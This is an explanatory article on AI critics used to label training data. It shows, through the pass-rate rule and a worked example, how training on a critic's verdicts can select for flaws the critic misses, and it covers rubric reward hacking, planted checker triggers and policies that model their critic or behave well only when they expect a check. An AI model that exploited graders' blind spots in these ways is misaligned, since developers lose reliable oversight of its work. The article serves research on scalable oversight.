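# Can a model learn to fool the AI critic that labels its training data?

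## What is an AI critic, and how do its criticisms become training labels?

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. Developers build critics because they train language models on grades, and human graders often cannot tell whether an answer is right. Few can check every claim in a long essay or find the one faulty line in a large program. The critic points to a passage and describes a flaw in it, and the grader, who may be a person or another model, considers this comment when choosing a grade.

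*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution tested whether the full path starts with the name of the folder. This check works on the obvious inputs, but a path such as "/safedir-old/payroll.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function can open a file it should refuse. A symbolic link, which is an entry in one folder that leads to a file elsewhere, can also defeat the check. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI, marked the check as insecure, gave both reasons and recommended a safer function.

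An experienced programmer might well catch this mistake in a function of a few lines, but would be more likely to miss it in a program of several thousand. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) pointed out that a model trained on human grades may therefore learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they systematically miss. The amount of work to check adds to the difficulty. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

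Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably grade without help. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on this problem, told Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that a critique model was the simplest assistant one could train for this purpose.

### From an answer to a training label

The model being trained is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, and means the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

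Suppose the policy receives the request for the file-opening function. It writes one answer or several different ones, since text generation involves chance. The critic takes the request and one answer and returns its comments; CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. The judge, a person or model, then grades the answer, with or without criticisms. The grade can be a mark from one to five, a pass or a fail, or a preference for one answer over another. It becomes a training label when developers use it to update the policy. The update adjusts the policy's parameters to make text like the well-graded answer more probable and text like the badly graded answer less probable. The updated policy then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

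In this basic loop, the critic's comments go only to the judge, and the policy receives a grade without the reasons for it. A good grade does not guarantee that an answer is correct. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a preference label marks the better of the available answers, all of which may be wrong.

The best-known form of the loop, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has no critic. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and use those preferences to train a reward model, a second model that takes an answer and returns a single number predicting how good people would find it. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy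 towards the kinds of answer that scored well. Most implementations also subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's output drifts away from that of the original model. Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning needs so many trials that asking a person about every one is usually impractical, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues observed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A critic can help produce the preferences that the reward model learns from, or help grade the policy's answers directly during training.

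Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a score. The policy generates N answers to the same question, the judge or reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, but developers can then train it on the winning answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

Either method is only as good as the scores, and selection can make rare scoring errors common. In an invented example, 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that the judge overlooks, and the judge scores these answers above every sound one. With N at 100, the system returns a flawed answer about 63% of the time, compared with 1% when it takes a single answer, because the chance that all hundred answers avoid the flaw is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or roughly 37%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, notes that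 a larger N may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a defect in the grading instead of by doing the task. The policy need not intend it. If graders pass the faulty folder check, training makes faulty folder checks more likely, just as it would make correct ones more likely if they passed. Over-optimisation is a related pattern in which, over the course of training, the score from an imperfect judge keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced it under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model to stand in for human opinion, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised a policy against those models. The large model's score for the policy's answers rose at first and later fell, both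 with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

"Critic" has long had another meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the critic estimates how much reward the system can expect from its present situation onwards. It outputs only a number, which the learning algorithm, rather than a judge, uses to work out how far a result beat expectations. An AI critic in the sense used here writes text about a particular answer. A developer could use both kinds in the same training run.

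### Three arrangements

The critic's distance from the label varies, and developers have three main arrangements to choose from.

A critic can advise a human grader. CriticGPT works this way, as does the earlier critic of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The grader reads the answer and the critic's comments, and can reject a false objection (a criticism of something that is not a flaw). The grader may also notice flaws the critic missed. This protection takes human time for every label.

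A critic can also advise a model judge. A second model, or the same model with different instructions, weighs the criticisms and gives the grade. This lets developers grade far more answers than they could with human judges. The judge may still overrule a false objection, but how much this helps depends on whether the judge and the critic make different mistakes.

Finally, the critic's own verdict can be the reward, with no separate judge. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for code by rewarding comments that led another, fixed model to correct its programs. They report that the resulting critics also work as generative reward models, which write out an assessment as part of scoring an answer. Other established methods also use a model's verdict as the label. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed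 for its Claude models, a language model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle, and its choice becomes a preference label. In rubric-based training, a model scores the policy's answer against a list of criteria, often written for the individual question, and the score determines the reward.

A critic that works well in one of these arrangements may work badly in another. Trębacz and colleagues describe how OpenAI separates the checks it uses in training from the reviewer it offers to programmers. Programmers who get too many false alarms stop reading the comments, so the reviewer leaves out doubtful ones and misses some bugs as a result. In training, OpenAI tolerates false alarms to catch as many errors as possible. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code-writing model that over-optimises for its reward signal in training may produce overly cautious or stylised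 code. A critic's success as an adviser to programmers is therefore weak evidence that it would be a good source of reward.

Switching from human to model labels changes the errors as well as the cost. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. Human graders disagree with one another and with themselves, but much of that noise averages out over many labels. A model judge is more consistent, so its mistakes tend to recur on the same sort of answer and push the policy the same way each time. This is the type of error that matters most when the labels feed back into training. Lambert's rule is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and people share some biases too. For example, a confident tone can sway a whole pool of graders.

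### Why criticism was expected to help

The case for critics is that checking a flaw is easier than finding one. To find the hole in the folder check, a grader has to think, unprompted, of a neighbouring folder with a similar name, or of symbolic links. Once the critic has written the comment, the grader only has to check whether "/safedir-old" starts with "/safedir". More generally, Saunders and colleagues assume that judging the assistance must be simpler than judging the original task. If it is, people can first train a critic on the easier job of writing checkable comments, and then use it to grade answers that are too hard for them to grade alone.

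This rests on a broader claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues made that claim one of the two assumptions of their 2018 research programme, but limited it to "many tasks". Leike later defended it with examples from several fields in his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least a thousand hours to write. Reviewing it takes about twelve hours, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. This agreement doesn't prove that their decisions were right, since two committees can fall for the same weak paper. The essay also gives counterexamples, such as that it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine.

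There is some direct evidence for code. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer a small fraction of the computation that the code-writing model had used, and it still found a large share of the serious problems that programmers had already confirmed. As they reduced the reviewer's computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test contained only problems that people had identified, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewer finds the bugs that people overlook, where graders most need a critic.

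Two objections apply directly to training. The first is that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Leike concedes this in his essay, adding that if reviewers cannot safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what it hides. This matters even if the policy is not trying to deceive anyone, because training favours answers that pass the grader and so can select for the flawed answers that are hardest to catch. The second objection concerns how the critic is trained. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on human ratings of its comments. Filan suggested to Leike that such a process might produce criticisms that merely sound good to people, and that a policy trained with their help would then be free only of the faults that *seem* like faults. Leike agreed that the concern was valid and should be measured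 by experiment.

Critics are one of several proposed ways to use AI to help evaluate AI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two models take turns making short statements and a human judge decides which gave the more true and useful information. In recursive reward modelling (Leike et al., 2018), people use the models they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one, and repeat the step as the tasks get harder.

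Checking a flaw is easier than finding one, but this helps the judge only with flaws that the critic mentions. When the critic reports nothing, the judge must again decide without help whether a long and plausible answer is sound. If the judge then passes a flawed answer, the label rewards the flaw. The question is whether a policy trained on such labels learns to write correct answers or answers whose flaws the critic does not report.

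## How do training labels reveal a critic's weaknesses?

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI proposed to make AI systems act as people intend by training models on human feedback, training models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually training models to do alignment research themselves. On 1 December 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, replied on the forum LessWrong with *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, written on behalf of his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. The post praised OpenAI for publishing a plan, although Yudkowsky and another colleague, Nate Soares, disagreed with the plan itself. It also asked readers to write down their own objections before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs.

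A reader called DaemonicSigil took up the invitation and responded to each part of the plan. DaemonicSigil thought that using models to point out flaws was probably better than not doing so, but unlikely to add much, because a policy could try to fool the critic just as it would try to fool a person. The policy would not even need a realistic model of the world to do this, because "using the critic to inform the training labels leaks information about the critic".

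The word "try" suggests a policy that sets out to deceive, but the claim about leaking does not depend on one.

### How the leak works

In the file-opening example, suppose the critic nearly always objects when a solution confuses "/safedir" with "/safedir-old", but seldom notices when a symbolic link can defeat the solution. The policy's answers vary by chance, and some contain each mistake. Most answers that confuse the folder names fail, while most that ignore symbolic links pass and receive the same label as correct answers. The training update therefore makes the text of those passing answers more probable, as it would for correct ones. In the next batch, more answers ignore symbolic links and fewer confuse the folder names.

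After enough repetitions, the policy tends to produce flaws in the critic's blind spot (a kind of flaw that the critic misses far more often than others). The policy has never seen the critic's comments, instructions or parameters, and it doesn't need to represent a critic at all. A course of antibiotics can similarly leave behind resistant bacteria without the bacteria having any information about the drug.

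A single pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit of information, but training uses many thousands of labels, which together show how often the critic and judge accept each kind of answer. Training on these labels adjusts the policy's parameters so that it tends to write whatever kinds of answer passed.

Developers can't train a policy on the critic's labels without revealing the critic's oversights to it. The policy learns to write good answers because training makes whatever passes more probable, and it learns what the critic overlooks in the same way. Human graders' labels reveal their oversights too, a problem DaemonicSigil raised in the part of the comment about human feedback.

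All this assumes that the critic has blind spots to find. DaemonicSigil expected them because neural networks generally have many adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network gets badly wrong despite handling ordinary inputs well. The comment compared patching these one by one to a long game of whack-a-mole. It was about learned reward in general, but a critic is also a neural network. The argument makes blind spots likely, but it doesn't show how often a particular policy would run into one.

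That frequency matters because labels carry information only about answers that the policy writes. If no answer ever contains the symbolic-link mistake, no label can reward it. Other training arrangements reveal more. Some developers show the policy the critic's comments so that it can revise its answer, which reveals what the critic noticed as well as whether the answer passed. If the grader's score is a smooth function of its input, a learning algorithm can also calculate how a small change to the answer would affect the score, and then push the policy toward changes that none of its answers has yet included. A critic that returns only pass or fail therefore reveals almost as little as it can while still supplying labels.

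### The pass-rate rule

The simplest loop to analyse keeps only the answers that pass and retrains the policy to imitate them. We can sort the policy's answers into kinds, such as "correct", "confuses folder names" and "ignores symbolic links". For each kind, s is its share of the policy's answers, and p is its pass rate, the share of answers of that kind that the critic and judge accept.

Out of all the answers, a fraction s × p both belong to that kind and pass. Adding up this product over every kind gives P, the fraction of all answers that pass. The kind's share of the kept answers is therefore s × p ÷ P. If the retrained policy reproduces the mix of answers in its training data, this is also the kind's share of the next batch:

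new share = old share × pass rate ÷ overall pass rate

Dividing by the overall pass rate makes the new shares add up to 100%. After t rounds, each kind's share is proportional to s × pᵗ, where s is its starting share and p is its pass rate. If one kind passes twice as often as another, the ratio between their shares doubles every round. The kind with the highest pass rate gains on all the others every round and eventually makes up nearly all the answers, as long as its starting share was above zero, however small. Biologists use the same equation to describe natural selection among types that reproduce at different rates.

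The formula doesn't include whether an answer is correct, so correctness affects the outcome only as far as it raises the pass rate. In this sense the critic's mistakes become targets, which led DaemonicSigil to conclude that a critic must produce every strong and relevant criticism.

The overall pass rate can never fall from one round to the next. The new rate is the average of p² divided by the average of p, and the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. A developer who watches only this number will see steady improvement, whichever kind of answer is spreading.

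### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes programs, and its flawed programs come in three types. Type A programs crash on ordinary input. Type B programs work on ordinary input but fail on unusual cases, such as an empty file. Type C programs suppress an error and continue as if they had succeeded. Of the flawed programs, 60% are type A, 39% are type B and 1% are type C. The critic is good at spotting crashes and poor at spotting hidden errors, so it passes 1% of type A programs, 5% of type B and 90% of type C. It passes all good programs.

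A developer who tests this critic before training will find that it catches 96.55% of flawed programs. Of the 3.45% it misses, 0.6 percentage points are type A (60% of flawed programs × a 1% miss rate), 1.95 are type B (39% × 5%) and 0.9 are type C (1% × 90%).

Now suppose the task is hard and only 0.1% of the policy's first programs are good. A batch of 10,000 then contains about 10 good programs, 5,994 of type A, 3,896 of type B and 100 of type C. The critic passes all 10 good ones, along with about 60 of type A, 195 of type B and 90 of type C. Type C therefore makes up about a quarter of the roughly 355 programs used for retraining, up from 1% of the original batch.

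| | First batch | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good programs | 0.1% | 2.8% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Type A (crashes) | 59.9% | 16.9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Type B (fails on unusual cases) | 39.0% | 54.9% | 9.6% | 0.6% |
| Type C (hides errors) | 1.0% | 25.4% | 79.9% | 87.4% |
| All programs that pass | 3.5% | 28.6% | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| Flawed programs that the critic catches | 96.6% | 73.5% | 19.7% | 10.6% |

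The critic's catch rate on flawed programs falls to 73.5% after one round and 19.7% after two, although it still catches 99% of type A, 95% of type B and 10% of type C, as it did in the first test. The overall rate falls because the policy has almost stopped writing the flaws that the critic usually catches. The test before training measured the critic on a mix of programs that the policy no longer writes.

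The pass rate rises from 3.5% to about 91% over the same three rounds, while the share of good programs rises only from 0.1% to 12%. Training makes good programs 120 times as common, but a program that passes the critic is still far more likely to contain hidden errors than to work.

The result depends heavily on how common good answers are at the start. If half of the first programs are good and the flawed half has the same mix as before, about 97% are good after one round and about 99% after three. The catch rate on flawed programs falls exactly as before, to 73.5%, then 19.7%, then 10.6%, but so few flawed programs remain that this hardly matters.

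This happens because good programs and type C programs both pass nearly all the time, so a few rounds of selection remove types A and B but leave the ratio of good programs to type C almost unchanged. When 0.1% of programs are good, type C is ten times as common as good programs at the start and still about seven times as common after three rounds. When half are good, good programs start out a hundred times as common as type C and remain far more common. A critic with a blind spot can therefore be very useful on tasks the policy already does fairly well, but it is much less useful where correct answers are rare, which is often where people most want a critic's help.

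Good programs do eventually outnumber the rest in this example, because they pass 100% of the time and type C passes 90%. The ratio of good programs to type C grows by a ninth each round. Good programs start at 0.1% of all programs, overtake type C after 22 rounds, and reach 99% after 66.

The distribution of the critic's misses causes more trouble than their number. A different critic could also catch 96.6% of flawed programs in the first batch but miss every type equally often. Each flawed type would then pass about 3.4% of the time, so none would have an advantage over the others. Starting again from 0.1% good programs, about 96% would be good after three rounds, compared with 12% for the critic with the blind spot. Someone comparing only the average catch rates would judge the two critics equally good.

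### What false objections do

Real critics sometimes object to good programs, which the example so far has left out, and these false objections can reverse the long-run outcome. Suppose the critic finds imaginary faults in 15% of good programs and the judge accepts them, so that only 85% of good programs pass. Type C still passes 90% of the time, which is now the highest pass rate, so the rule implies that it must eventually take over.

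This may take a long time. If half of the first programs are good, the share of good programs rises to 98.8% after three rounds, because types A and B disappear first. The share then falls slowly as type C gains about 6% on good programs each round. Type C overtakes them after 81 rounds. If the critic objected to half of all good programs, type C would overtake them after only eight rounds.

The overall pass rate rises throughout, even while the share of good programs falls. This is over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues produced the same rise and fall in true quality with reward models. A developer who stopped after three rounds would have an excellent policy and might reasonably conclude that more training would improve it further.

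False objections can therefore worsen the long-run outcome of training as well as slow it down. OpenAI's team tolerates more false objections in training than in its reviewer for programmers, to catch more errors. Under the pass-rate rule, this trade helps if the extra strictness lowers the pass rate of the worst blind spot by a larger proportion than that of good answers. If the strictness only makes the critic harsher on flaws it already catches, while also lowering the pass rate of good answers, the long-run outcome gets worse.

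The outcome also depends heavily on whether the critic's false objections are random. The calculation above gives every good program the same 15% chance of rejection. The critic might instead always reject the same 15% of good programs, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar style. One round of selection would then remove that style. The remaining good programs would pass every time and beat type C after all, but the policy's programs would be less varied in style.

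The same reasoning applies to type C, with a worse result. If its 90% pass rate means that nine in ten type C programs always pass and the rest always fail, selection removes the failing ones within one round. From then on, type C passes every time, just as good programs do. When two kinds of answer have the same pass rate, training on these labels can't change the ratio between them. A policy that starts with 0.1% good programs would settle at about 10% good and 90% type C.

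### What the example leaves out

The critic in the example never changes, but developers can keep training it while the policy learns. In *RLAC* (2025), for example, the critic and the policy train against each other. The critic may then learn to catch an error it used to miss once that error becomes common in the policy's answers, before it appears in most of them.

The example also fixes the kinds of answer, so the policy never invents a new flaw. This makes the critic look harder to fool than it would be in practice. A real policy can combine habits in ways that didn't appear in its first batch, and some of these combinations may pass more often than type C does. But fixing the kinds of answer also leaves out a benefit of training. In the example, good programs spread only because the policy copies them. A real policy may learn a general habit from a good program, such as testing for an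 empty file, and so write good programs where it would have written type B ones.

The example treats each batch as infinitely large, so every kind of program appears in its exact proportion. If good programs make up 0.1% of the policy's output and the first batch contains only 1,000 programs, there is a 37% chance that it contains no good program. The retrained policy then has none to imitate. By chance, a batch can also miss programs that exploit a blind spot in the critic. If only one program in a million hid its errors, a batch of 10,000 would contain such a program about 1% of the time, and training might never include one. Larger batches are more likely to contain both good programs and programs that exploit the critic's weaknesses.

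Most developers also train more gently than this loop does. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, as in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, and this limits how far any kind of answer can spread. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, a fail earns 0, and the penalty has weight β. The policy with the highest reward minus penalty then gives each kind a share proportional to its starting share times e^(p/β), where p is its chance of passing. In the example with 0.1% good programs, a β of 0.2 leaves type C with about 41% of all programs, against 87% after three rounds of the simple loop. Good programs get about 7%. A heavier penalty holds back both type C and good programs further, because it applies to any change in the policy, good or bad.

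Preference labels also slow the process. Suppose the policy writes two programs at a time, and the one that passes is preferred, with a random choice if both pass or both fail. Retraining on the preferred programs multiplies each kind's share by 1 + p − P, where p is that kind's pass rate and P is the overall pass rate, so a share can at most double each round. Type C takes seven rounds to exceed half of all programs, compared with two in the simple loop. The order of the kinds, from fastest-growing to fastest-shrinking, stays the same.

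These changes affect how fast and how far a blind spot spreads, but the policy is still under pressure to exploit it whenever some kind of flawed answer passes more often than the average answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether that pressure has a large effect on a real policy, because nobody knows in advance what kinds of answer a policy can produce or how often each would pass.

### Selection without intent, and policies that model the critic

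The example involves only blind selection. The policy happens to produce a flaw that the critic misses, and training makes that flaw more common. A policy could also fool its critic deliberately, by working out what the critic is likely to overlook and writing an answer that exploits it. This would require a realistic model of the world, whereas DaemonicSigil argues that the leak makes such a model unnecessary.

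Blind selection only strengthens whatever passed the critic, but a policy that models its critic doesn't have to wait for a useful flaw to turn up by chance. It can exploit a weakness it has never been rewarded for exploiting, and apply what it has learned about the critic to a new task. It might also behave well when it predicts a check and badly when it doesn't.

Another reply to Bensinger's post argued that this makes selection by behaviour useless once a model is capable enough, because an intelligent model that knows developers are selecting it for certain behaviour will show that behaviour whatever its real aims. Its good behaviour is therefore no evidence of good aims. This is a much stronger claim than the one about leaking labels, because it requires a model that has its own aims, understands its training and acts on that understanding. The leak requires only that some flawed answers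 pass the critic and that training teaches the model to copy them.

Language models may not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. A further reply in the thread pointed out that they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about persuasion and deceit, so they already contain a good deal of information about how people judge things. A policy can therefore start with rough information about what graders tend to miss, and training on the labels then corrects and refines it for the particular critic.

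Blind selection could even produce a policy that models its critic. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If answers that follow reasoning about the grader pass more often than other answers, training makes that reasoning more common, as it does any other habit that raises the pass rate. This can happen without anyone intending it, including the policy, at least at first.

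The difference matters when developers replace the critic. Blind selection gives a policy habits that suit one critic. If the new critic notices hidden errors, those habits start to fail, and training on the new labels starts to remove them. But a policy that has learned to reason about its critic could look for the new critic's weaknesses from its first answer.

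## Must a critic find every flaw?

DaemonicSigil concluded from the leak that a critic must produce all the strong and relevant criticisms of an answer, because the policy could otherwise learn to produce flaws the critic doesn't report. This standard excludes spelling mistakes and matters of taste, but few human reviewers could meet it for a long program. Whether a critic has to meet it depends on how the judge turns criticisms into a label.

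### What each labelling rule requires

With pass-or-fail labels, the judge can fail any answer that receives at least one valid and serious criticism. Saunders and colleagues used essentially this rule when they measured how well criticisms separate good answers from poor ones. Suppose a program opens files outside "/safedir", crashes on an empty file and deletes its own log. It fails as soon as the critic demonstrates one of these flaws, and reporting the other two would not change the label. A critic could therefore miss two-thirds of all flaws without causing a wrong label, as long as it reports at least one in every bad answer.

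A critic can also report nearly all flaws and still cause problems in training. Suppose 90 faulty programs contain two flaws each and ten more contain one each, and the critic reports every flaw in the 90 and none in the ten. Its coverage (the share of important flaws it reports) is 180 out of 190, or about 95%. But the other ten programs all pass, and training makes programs like them more common.

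When the judge compares two answers, the critic has to find the flaws that decide which is better. Suppose program X can open files outside the folder, while program Y merely has confusing variable names. If the critic reports the security hole, the judge picks Y, whether or not the critic also mentions the names. If the critic reports nothing, the judge has to guess. If it reports only the confusing names, the judge picks X, so a true but minor criticism does more harm than reporting nothing. A flaw that both programs share doesn't affect the choice, but the policy doesn't learn from that label to avoid it.

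Saunders and colleagues first tried using criticisms to help people compare answers, treating the combined view of five people as the correct choice. Human-written criticisms made a single grader more accurate, but the gain from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise.

The critic has to find the most flaws when the score subtracts points for each one. Suppose a program starts with 10 points and loses 5 for opening files outside the folder, 3 for crashing when a file is missing and 1 for an unclear error message. A program with all three flaws should get 1 point. If the critic misses the crash, the program gets 4, and the policy would gain nothing by fixing the crash. The critic has to point out every flaw that affects the score, because criticizing one flaw doesn't subtract the points for another.

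Rubric-based training often uses scores of this kind, and a criterion missing from the rubric has the same effect as a criticism the critic never makes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics on medical and scientific questions. Even when a strong model checked the criteria, AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. No human expert settled which judges were right, so the experiment is better evidence that the two ways of grading disagreed than of how much quality fell.

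Adding up points also lets a policy offset a serious flaw with easy gains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a test on answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the most important advice from an answer lowered its reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Training on this reward lifted a small model's score on detailed medical checklists from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0, although an AI model, not a physician, applied those criteria.

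The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave points only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the loss, because it moved the reward closer to a pass-or-fail rule, under which one failure is enough to fail an answer. Grouping helped much less with flaws that no criterion named. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered an answer's score by only 1.4 points under the grouped criteria, and by 5.8 points after the researchers added explicit conditions against such failures.

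DaemonicSigil's requirement is therefore nearly correct for additive scores but too strict for pass-or-fail labels. Under any of these rules, though, the critic must find something decisive in each bad answer the policy might learn to write.

### Random and systematic misses

A miss is random if it depends on chance alone. The policy can't learn to cause random misses, because no habit of writing makes them more likely. A systematic miss depends on some property of the answer, so answers with that property keep their advantage round after round. This is why, in the worked example, a critic that missed every kind of flaw at the same rate did so much better than one that missed mainly hidden errors.

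Repeated readings also reduce random misses. If a critic overlooks a flaw on half of its readings, it will overlook that flaw on all of eight independent readings only about 0.4% of the time. But if the critic doesn't recognise symbolic links as a danger, it will miss them on all eight.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors triggered by a particular word, planting each kind in an otherwise perfect automatic checker for arithmetic problems. The checker gave only verdicts, not criticisms, but its errors affected the model being trained through the labels, as a critic's would. When the checker passed wrong answers or failed right ones at random, at rates of 20% or 50%, training generally took longer but ended at a similar level of accuracy. When it passed every answer containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed because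 the model learned to write Python-like code that it could not run, followed by an arbitrary number. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving too early.

In one comparison, a checker that initially let fewer wrong answers through led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues first had the checker accept wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. They then had it accept only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The one-sided errors probably did more harm because they all pushed the model in the same direction.

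Some systematic errors did no harm. Planted passwords that were rare at first and usually accompanied wrong answers became even rarer during training. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that the policy did not exploit a password that worked only half the time. Correct answers passed every time, so they had the advantage in the long run. A critic therefore need not find every flaw, provided that the policy seldom writes the flaws it misses or that those flaws pass less often than good work does.

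Random errors can also harm training. Suppose a critic passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, with the errors falling at random. Good answers then pass 60 percentage points more often than bad ones, compared with 100 under perfect labels. Learning slows as this difference shrinks, stops when it reaches zero, and reverses when bad answers pass more often than good ones. Gupta and Joshi also found that random errors can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for drifting from the original model. In one study, accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

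Omitting criteria at random can even be a remedy, because a policy can rely on a permanent gap in the criteria but can't predict one that changes randomly. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the policy never optimises against the same rubric twice.

### The price of a longer list

A critic that lists everything that might be wrong catches more flaws, but each extra comment on a good answer is another chance to make a false objection. Suppose each comment on a good program has a 5% chance of being a false objection that the judge accepts, these errors are independent, and one accepted criticism is enough to fail the program. Then 5% of good programs fail with one comment, 34% with eight and 64% with twenty. Letting a single criticism decide the label therefore makes coverage easiest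 but also makes false objections most damaging. By the pass-rate rule, those objections can give answers in the critic's blind spot the advantage in the long run.

Longer lists also take up the judge's attention. In an early trial by Saunders and colleagues, people looking for flaws in summaries found 0.74 per summary without help, 1.06 with four model-written criticisms and 1.31 with eight. They spent no more time with eight criticisms than with none, and slightly less with four than with eight, so lists of this length did not overwhelm them. But the summaries took no more than about ten minutes to judge, and a critic that listed everything doubtful in a large program could produce hundreds of comments.

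People let some false objections through. In the later, main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the writers of some deliberately misleading summaries checked the criticisms that other people had submitted. They judged 71% of the criticisms made with the model's help to be valid, and 73% of those made without it. More than a quarter were invalid either way, and the model's suggestions hardly changed the rate. Some of the valid criticisms were trivial.

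Experiments with automatic graders suggest that wrongly failing good answers usually does less harm than wrongly passing bad ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained on perfect labels scored 20.8 on programming problems. The researchers added random errors to the labels, which left good programs only 30 percentage points more likely to pass than bad ones. The score fell to 16.0 when most of the errors were good programs marked as failing, and to 14.6 when most were bad programs marked as passing. This supports making a critic somewhat more inclined to object, but the difference between the two scores is small and the errors were random.

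Systematic false objections can distort the policy in a different way. Egashira and colleagues set their checker to fail every correct answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese. Another stayed in English but inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both kept improving at arithmetic, but more slowly.

### The missing answer key

DaemonicSigil argued that a developer can train a critic to stop missing flaws only on tasks that have an objective source of truth. The developer can use that source to list the criticisms the critic should have made, then update the critic on those it left out. The tasks that most need a critic have no such source, so the developer has to train the critic where the full list is available and hope that the habit of making every strong criticism carries over to harder tasks.

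Addition is an example of a task with a full answer key. In one of the artificial tasks that Saunders and colleagues used, a model gave the sum of 505,579 and 900,050 as 1,505,629. The correct sum is 1,405,629, so a simple program can report that the sixth digit from the right should be a 4. The program can do this for every wrong digit in every answer, so it can catch every flaw the critic misses.

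For most real tasks, ground truth is much less informative, even where it exists. A failed software test proves that a program is wrong but may not show which line is at fault, and a program that passes every test may still have a flaw that nobody tested for. Developers can partly solve this by planting flaws themselves, since they then know exactly what the critic should find. But people can plant only the flaws they think of, and the policy may start to make different ones.

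A person who can confirm a criticism may not notice when it is missing. For example, someone who has never thought of symbolic links can't penalise a critic for failing to mention them. Human feedback can therefore make a critic's comments more accurate without revealing which flaws the critic missed.

Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People who label programs as secure or insecure will label the vulnerable ones secure, and a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. A critic instead learns which comments people can confirm, so it might describe the unknown vulnerability because it predicts that a person could verify it. A critic can therefore surpass its trainers without a complete answer key. This makes the lack of a key less damaging than DaemonicSigil suggested, but the developer still has no way of knowing when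 the critic's list of flaws is complete.

### The comparison with covering every mode

DaemonicSigil compared the critic's task to a known problem with generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. That data usually falls into clusters, or modes. Pictures of handwritten digits have at least ten, one for each digit. Mode collapse occurs when a model produces only a few of them, such as convincing ones and sevens but no fours. DaemonicSigil thought researchers had more or less solved mode collapse by late 2022, but argued that covering every mode is a different and much harder problem.

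For a critic, the modes are the different valid criticisms of an answer. A randomly chosen example from Saunders and colleagues shows that a critic's list of comments can contain only one criticism. They sampled eight comments on a summary about the American politician Mike Pompeo and removed the duplicates. All five that remained were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and two of them suggested the wrong correction. One example can't show how often this happens.

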